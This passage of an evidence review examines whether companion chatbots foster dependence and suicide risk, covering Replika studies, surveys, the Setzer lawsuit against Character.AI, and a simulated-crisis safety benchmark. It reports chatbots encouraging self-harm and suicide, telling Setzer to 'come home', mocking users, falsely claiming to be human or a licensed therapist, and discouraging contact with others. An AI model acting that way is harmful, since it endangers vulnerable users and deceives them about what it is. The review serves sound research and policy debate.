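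Other evidence suggests that distress leads to dependence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. The adolescents' wishes for emotional escape and social connection partly explained the link. We would expect this if chatbots mostly attract unhappy people, though dependence on AI in general may have different effects from dependence on a companion chatbot.

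### Relief and obligation among Replika users

Two studies of Replika done at around the same time give very different impressions of it. In late 2021, Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month (*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, 2024). Thirty of them, or 3%, said without being asked that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. One thought it had "almost certainly" done so at least once.

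The students were unusually lonely, with 43% scoring as severely or very severely lonely, but 90% felt they had medium or high social support. Outside the group of thirty, about 23% said Replika had stimulated their relationships with people, 8% said it had displaced them, and most mentioned neither. If these self-reports are accurate, displacement is less common than critics think.

We should take the thirty reports seriously, but they don't establish that Replika saved thirty lives. People can't know what they would have done without Replika, and most people with suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide. The survey also couldn't reach anyone who had died, and it excluded people who had quit within a month. Maples and colleagues warn that selection bias could affect the positive findings. At the time, Replika used scripts written by clinical psychologists for some conversations and referred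 users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines. Some of the benefit may have come from those safeguards rather than from companionship, and other products may not have them.

Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, analysed 582 posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum from 2017 to 2021. Of these, 218 described negative experiences and 144 described positive ones, with some describing both. The researchers use "emotional dependence" more strictly than usual, to mean continuing an excessive attachment despite the distress it causes. Some users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions and that they had to look after it. Laestadius and colleagues argue that this makes dependence on Replika more like a bad relationship with a person than like ordinary overuse of technology. Users also described harm from inappropriate replies when they were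 in need.

The researchers searched a forum for enthusiasts for words such as "depressed" and "suicidal", so we can't infer from their counts how common these experiences are. The two studies are compatible and may describe effects of the same design. The thirty students were more likely than the others to see Replika as human-like. A user who believes a companion cares may find it easier to confide in during a crisis and also harder to leave.

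Chat histories can be used to check what users report from memory. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. They found behaviour relevant to emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support, in 63% of the histories, but signs of harm from the relationship in only 12 (10.5%). Treating every sign of reliance as harm would therefore exaggerate the problem. However, the histories may miss some harm, because a transcript won't usually show that someone has stopped seeing friends, and half of the histories that could be dated covered only a few hours.

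Losing a companion chatbot can be painful even for someone who benefited from it. Before Replika's company removed erotic role-play in February 2023, Laestadius and colleagues had found that changes to the app's features distressed dependent users. The removal also distressed users on the forum they had studied, and users there later looked for ways to live with a companion that responded differently. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research cited by Nguyen and colleagues.

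This is some of the clearest evidence that emotional dependence exists, since distress at separation is part of its definition. It doesn't show that the users would have been better off without the companion, because people also grieve for relationships that were good for them. It does mean that a company can hurt people by suddenly withdrawing a feature, even for safety reasons.

### People with suicidal thoughts

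The most direct evidence about suicidal users comes from *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Just over half had experienced suicidal ideation in the past year. They reported about as much benefit from AI as the others did, but more reliance on it (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more exposure to what the researchers call harm-facilitating behaviour (by 0.57).

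Harm-facilitating behaviour here means the chatbot encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged the person from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. At least one of these was reported by 54% of participants. The proportion was 44% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 67% among people with such thoughts, and 90% among the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. Only 3% of all participants said their conversations were often harmful or destabilising, so many people who had experienced such behaviour still found AI helpful on the whole.

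People who used AI more often for support were no more likely to report harm-facilitating behaviour. This fits the rival explanation, that unsafe answers cause the harm, better than the idea that more use means more harm. People in crisis may get more bad answers because they raise more dangerous subjects. But people who relied on AI more did report more harm-facilitating behaviour, so dependence could still matter. The survey relied on people's memories, collected data at only one point in time and didn't distinguish companion products from general assistants.

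The most common reason participants gave for choosing AI over a person was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62%). Only 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, and 71% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. One participant who was in therapy used AI during panic attacks to avoid being a burden. Many of these people therefore had someone they could have turned to, which counts against the view that people use chatbots mainly because they lack human support.

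Varadarajan and colleagues suspect that confiding in AI may prolong people's fear of being a burden by giving them fewer chances to learn that others would respond with care. They didn't test this, and their question about burdening people didn't measure the deeper conviction described by the interpersonal theory of suicide. Chatbots might also help people reach out to others. Participants whose chatbots suggested contacting a friend or relative had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted, but there was no such link for suggestions of professional help.

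Staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was very important to 107 participants, and 61% of them said that AI often or almost always helped with this. Like the Replika students' reports, this makes it unlikely that chatbots only harm suicidal people. However, the other 39% did not report such regular help.

### Teenagers' reports of encouragement to self-harm

Criminal justice professors Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports that 60% had used conversational chatbots. Of those users, 60% gave friendship as a reason, 49% emotional or mental health support, and more than a third romantic companionship. According to Nagata and colleagues, 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and 13.0% that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

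It isn't clear whether those percentages refer to users or to all the teenagers. Florida Atlantic University describes the overall harm figure both ways, while *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) applies it to users. About 270 teenagers, or 8% of the sample, reported encouragement of suicidal thoughts if the 13.0% refers to users, and about 450 did if it refers to everyone. Either number would be alarming if the reports are accurate.

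There are reasons to be cautious about these reports. Boys, 13-year-olds and heterosexual teenagers were more likely to report many of the harms. The result for heterosexual teenagers surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had found more online risk among LGBTQ+ teenagers. Some respondents may have answered carelessly or as a joke, which can inflate reports of uncommon experiences. Others may have been describing role-play or a reply they misunderstood. The reports also don't show whether the teenagers later had suicidal thoughts or acted on them.

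### Turning OpenAI's estimate into a number of people

In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, a figure that Varadarajan and colleagues cite. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* put the number of ChatGPT users at about 800 million. If all of them used it every week, the estimate would imply:

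800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

The 1.2 million figure is a good reason to care about how ChatGPT responds to suicidal people, but we can't tell from it whether ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. For that we would at least need the rate among similar people who don't use it. If that rate were also 0.15%, ChatGPT users would be at no higher risk. If it were 0.10%, users' risk would be 50% higher than non-users', and 400,000 more users would be planning suicide than we would expect. If it were 0.30%, users would have half the risk of non-users.

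Suicidal thoughts are common enough that any very popular product will have many suicidal users. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites a 2023 government survey in which 20.4% of American high school students had considered attempting suicide, so we would expect many teenage chatbot users to have considered it even if chatbots had no effect.

OpenAI's figure is also limited because it counts what people type. It leaves out people who are planning suicide but don't mention it, and it may include some who are writing fiction. Small error rates also matter a great deal because the conversations being counted are rare. If the detection system wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users, it would add about 800,000 people to the count. A fair comparison with non-users would require giving both groups the same questionnaire, since non-users type nothing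 to ChatGPT.

Even a higher rate among users wouldn't show that companion chatbots increase suicide risk, because distress may have led users to the chatbot. Researchers would need to measure suicidal thoughts before people start using companion chatbots, then follow users and similar non-users for long enough to see who gets worse. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found no such research on young people as of August 2026. There doesn't seem to be any on adults either. A study of several thousand teenagers would be feasible if it tracked suicide attempts, which are much more common than deaths. In the government survey, 9.5% of high school students reported having attempted suicide.

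## Deaths, lawsuits and safety tests

Without such studies, the evidence on the last link comes mostly from individual deaths and from tests in which researchers pretend to be in crisis. These sources show in detail what chatbots write to people at risk, but little about how often those messages lead to harm.

### The death of Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI for about ten months. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both men. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a May ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises her allegations, which were never tested at trial.

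Garcia blamed the app's design. Characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm", displayed the dots that messaging apps show while someone types, and often insisted that they were real people. The app was rated 12 and over until August 2024, but the company didn't confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. Setzer talked mainly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, often in romantic or sexual role-play. He also talked with a character that claimed to be a licensed therapist.

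The steps she alleged closely match the critics' four links. Within a couple of months Setzer was addicted to the app, and he wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without the character Daenerys. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and left the school basketball team, while the character asked him to stay faithful to it and ignore other women. His mental health and schoolwork declined. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but didn't know about Character.AI and suspected social media. In late February his parents took away his phone to help him. Five days later he found it and told the character he could come home to it right then, and it encouraged him to. He died soon afterwards.

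That last exchange fits the rival account, in which an unsafe answer causes the harm, at least as well as it fits the four links. "Coming home" refers indirectly to death, and chatbots often miss such hints. Zuromski and colleagues describe a test in which researchers posed as a teenage girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea. Megan Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to talk to a human who could help (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025).

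In another exchange in the complaint, Setzer wrote that the world was cruel but that he would keep living to get back to the character. The attachment may have given him a reason to live for a while, as some Replika users say theirs did, even if it was also drawing him away from everyone else.

### What the court decided, and how the case ended

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, the company argued that holding it liable would violate its users' right to receive protected speech, and Google argued that it had no role in the death. Character.AI compared its characters to those in video games, which American courts treat as protected expression. It also argued that the app was a service, so the law on defective products didn't apply, and that it had no special relationship with Setzer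 that would create a legal duty to him. Google also argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether they would add up to a valid claim. Her ruling, which Garcia attached to her Senate testimony, settled some legal questions for the purposes of the case and left others open:

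- The app counted as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the missing age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it.
- The company could invoke its users' free-speech rights, but it hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Conway was "not prepared" to hold that they were, and left the question for later.
- Garcia had said enough to proceed with her claims of negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices, the last partly because of the human-like design.
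- Her claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on her failed.

Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* explains that Google stayed in the case partly because Garcia alleged that it had in effect manufactured a component of the app. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls Conway's treatment of the speech question cursory.

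Her distinction between design and expression would have been hard to apply at trial. When a character claims to be in love with a user, the claim is expression, but the company may also have designed the product in a way that tends to produce such claims. Much of what critics object to in companion chatbots involves both design and expression.

Garcia agreed to settle her case against Character.AI, both its founders and Google, according to a filing of 7 January 2026 (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, CNN). The defendants also settled four other cases. The terms were undisclosed, and the filings contained no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court then dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026,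 *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

No judge or jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death. No court appears to have found any chatbot company liable for a user's suicide. *AI Chatbots*, an August 2026 report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), lists several lawsuits and investigations but no such judgment.

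### Kentucky's complaint, the bankruptcy and the case against OpenAI

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it used deceptive and addictive design to hook minors. In October the state released passages it had redacted. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) describes conversations from 2025 in which characters allegedly insulted users and encouraged them to starve or injure themselves. One user had emailed the company's help centre that March to report a character that mocked their mental illness and urged them to kill themselves.

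If the allegations are accurate, such conversations were still happening months after Garcia's lawsuit had made the danger public. But they provide little support for the argument about dependence, because a character that insults its user is neither warm nor sycophantic and could hurt a new user within minutes. The complaint leaves the circumstances unclear and doesn't give the users' ages, though it alleges that some were children. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour and couldn't. This is weak evidence that the company has fixed it, since one journalist can try only a few of its millions of characters.

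On 12 October 2026, days after those passages came out, Character.AI announced that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and reports that it also struggled to earn revenue. The company plans a court-supervised sale. Bankruptcy usually pauses private lawsuits against a company but often lets a state keep enforcing its laws, so Kentucky's case may continue. If no buyer keeps the service running, attached users could lose their companions, as Soulmate's users did.

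The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, have made much the same argument about a general-purpose assistant. They sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that their son began using ChatGPT for homework, came to treat it as a confidant and died by suicide after it validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies that its product was responsible. The alleged shift from homework help to confiding resembles the unplanned drift that Shi and colleagues describe. If the parents are right, a chatbot can become dangerous in this way even if it has no romantic persona and is not marketed as a friend, and rules limited to companion products would not cover it.

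### What 185 reports of harm contain

A larger collection of cases comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026), Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed 185 reports that the group gathered through its website, 95 from affected people and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each report.

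Romantic attachment to the AI appeared in 15 reports (8.1%), belief that the AI was conscious in 57 (30.8%) and suicidal ideation in 11 (5.9%). Three reports described a suicide attempt, and four, all second-hand, described a death by suicide. Delusions were much more common, with 102 reports. About 68% of the reports involved ChatGPT, 8% involved Character.AI and only one involved Replika, though ChatGPT also has far more users. Companionship was still the most common reason for use, at 20%.

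These percentages describe people who chose to fill in a form about harm, so they don't measure how common any harm is among chatbot users. They also can't show that romantic attachment is rarely harmful, because the form would miss people who are happily attached or too embarrassed to write in. Nobody verified the reports or the diagnoses.

The form's design probably affected the numbers too. The form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had become isolated and whether they had called the AI conscious or alive. Isolation appeared in 84% of these second-hand reports but 31% of first-hand ones. Relatives may notice a withdrawal that the person doesn't, or they may tick the box just because the form offers it. The second-hand form's list of harms included deaths but not suicidal thoughts, so the figure for suicidal thoughts is probably too low.

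Morrin and colleagues call their findings a preliminary signal, meaning a reason to investigate. Such reports can also reveal problems that researchers weren't looking for. These suggest that people focused on lonely teenagers and romantic characters may be overlooking adults (the median age was 35) who develop delusions while talking to a general-purpose assistant.

### Common Sense Media's tests and survey

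Common Sense Media has led the campaign over the risks of companion chatbots. In 2025 its researchers, working with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm laboratory, posed as teenagers on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. Stanford University's *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* reports that they easily elicited inappropriate conversation about sex, self-harm, violence and drugs. In one test, a researcher posing as a girl said she was hearing voices and thinking of going out into the woods. The companion replied that a trip for the two of them sounded like "a fun adventure".

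Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use companion chatbots. Nina Vasan, the Stanford psychiatrist who helped with the study, wants restrictions for minors, but she told Stanford that she would want more studies before deciding whether the apps are appropriate for children. She expects further evidence of both benefits and harms. She also said that young people know their companions are fantasy, but that the chatbots still feel like friends.

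According to Nolan, a survey published by Common Sense Media in July 2025 found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and over half used them regularly. A Pew Research Center survey later that year, cited by JCOTS, found that only 64% used chatbots of any kind. Part of the gap may be because more teenagers have tried chatbots than use them, but it also suggests that Common Sense Media defined companions broadly. The 72% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of teenagers with an artificial friend or partner.

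Zuromski and colleagues report that in the group's later tests, most general chatbots now offered crisis resources to simulated teenagers and responded much better to explicit statements about suicide. They still missed "breadcrumbs", warning signs spread over several messages. Companion chatbots struggled to avoid harmful replies even when the simulated teenager was explicit.

These methods have weaknesses. Zuromski and colleagues point out that nobody had compared the simulated messages with real conversations between teenagers and chatbots. Adults also decided what counted as a good reply without asking young people. Testers who try to elicit bad behaviour will find more of it than an ordinary user would, though this matters less for suicide than for most topics, because a person in crisis may steer the conversation just as persistently. The tests are good evidence that the safeguards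 of all three products could fail in 2025, but they don't show how often those safeguards failed for real teenagers.

### Companion and general chatbots in a simulated crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) compared companion products and general assistants under the same conditions, which the 2025 tests had not done. Most of the researchers were from Singapore's media and technology regulator. They used a language model to play six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, at two stages of crisis, first having suicidal thoughts and then explicitly planning suicide. Each simulated person talked to Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants ten times at each stage, for a total of 960 conversations of 20 turns each.

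A second language model, GPT-5.4, then checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as shaming the user, endorsing their hopelessness, acting as a substitute for professional care or helping with a plan. The table shows the share of conversations with at least five instances.

| Chatbot | Type | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI "Therapist" | Companion | 92.5% |
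| Character.AI "Bully Cheerleader" | Companion | 86.7% |
| Character.AI "Best Friend" | Companion | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | General | 82.5% |
| Replika | Companion | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General | 10.0% |

The companion products also got worse as the risk of suicide rose. Replika averaged 6 harmful behaviours per conversation with people who had suicidal thoughts and 18 with people who were planning suicide, while GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Liao and colleagues warn that the judging model may react more strongly to explicit content. That can't be the whole explanation, since it would have raised GPT-5.5's count too.

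This is strong evidence that companion products handled simulated crises badly in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence that companionship was the reason. Grok, a general assistant, did about as badly as the companions. The products also run on different models with different safety training, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these factors caused the failures. The three Character.AI characters, a friend, a bully and a therapist, ran on the same model and got similar scores. If a friendly persona were the main danger, we would expect the friend to do worse than the other two. A better test would run a plain assistant and a devoted companion on the same model and give both the same crisis.

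Using a language model as the judge adds some uncertainty. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours but didn't check how the judge marked the conversations. Only four of the six accepted the original definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that rose most among companion products at the planning stage. The judge was also an OpenAI model, like GPT-5.5, and may have favoured it. Even so, a moderate bias would hardly explain the gap between 17% and 85%.

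### Whether the deaths would have happened anyway

The cases and tests together establish that chatbots sometimes respond to suicidal people in ways that any clinician would consider dangerous, and they describe a believable path from such responses to a death. They can't establish how many deaths chatbots cause. By Liao and colleagues' account, Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users by 2024. If those users died by suicide at the American rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, the expected number of deaths would be:

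20,000,000 × 14 / 100,000 = 2,800 a year

The true number is probably different, since many users are young or live in other countries. Even if Character.AI had no effect on anyone, some of the users who died would have talked to it about dying. If it raised the risk by 5%, there would be 140 more deaths, and nobody could reliably tell those from the rest by reading transcripts. Counting lawsuits doesn't help much either, because lawyers choose the cases with the most shocking transcripts, and other families may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

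It is just as hard to say whether a particular person would have lived without the chatbot. Garcia alleged that Setzer's decline came after he started using the app, and that order of events supports her argument, as do the last messages. But mental illness often begins in adolescence, and his heavy use may have been an early sign of it. A complete record of his conversations might show which came first, but Garcia testified that the company had refused to let her see her son's final messages, calling them trade secrets.

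A chatbot's dangerous reply to a person at risk is a failure even if a better reply would not have saved them, and the company can fix it without waiting for proof that it caused a death.

### What companies and states have changed

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters and introduce age checks. Nolan reports that lawyers for the families had doubts about how the company would carry out the policy, and worried about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young users who had become dependent. OpenAI said that it was working with mental health professionals to strengthen ChatGPT's safeguards. When a 46-year-old podcaster reported that his Nomi companion had encouraged suicide, however, Nomi's makers declined to impose stricter controls because they were worried about censorship, according to Stanford University.

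States have moved faster than the federal government. New York passed the first law specific to chatbots in 2025, requiring operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation. California followed with SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing suicide-related content. For minors, it also bans sexually explicit material and requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, along with disclosure that the chatbot isn't human. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support for the bill after legislators added exemptions the industry had asked for. By August 2026, JCOTS had counted 16 more chatbot laws passed that year, out of about 100 bills. Congress had passed none, though a pending bill, the GUARD Act, would ban minors from AI companions.

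Most of these laws concern crisis protocols and disclosure, and do less to restrict human-like design. Some limit manipulative features and unpredictable rewards for minors. A Virginia bill that the legislature sent to JCOTS for study would have gone further by requiring companies to detect emotional dependence and reduce its risks. JCOTS suggests that chatbots should avoid simulated empathy, romance and personal pronouns by default, but that adults should be able to turn some of these features on. It admits there is little evidence that such features cause harm across the population, but argues that legislators waited too long for that kind of evidence about social media.

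The evidence for the crisis protocols is stronger. Liao and colleagues found that companion products referred simulated users to crisis services far less often than general assistants did (5.4% against 82.9%). This is a specific failure that companies can fix, since others have largely avoided it. People may not act on a referral, though. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none of whom had called the crisis line that the chatbot suggested.

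Reminders that a chatbot isn't human may do less than legislators hope, because many attached users already know they are talking to software, as Weizenbaum's secretary did. A reminder might help someone who believes the character is real, as Garcia alleged her son believed of Daenerys. Restricting chatbots' warmth would probably reduce attachment, but the trial by Kirk and colleagues gives little reason to expect it would also reduce loneliness.
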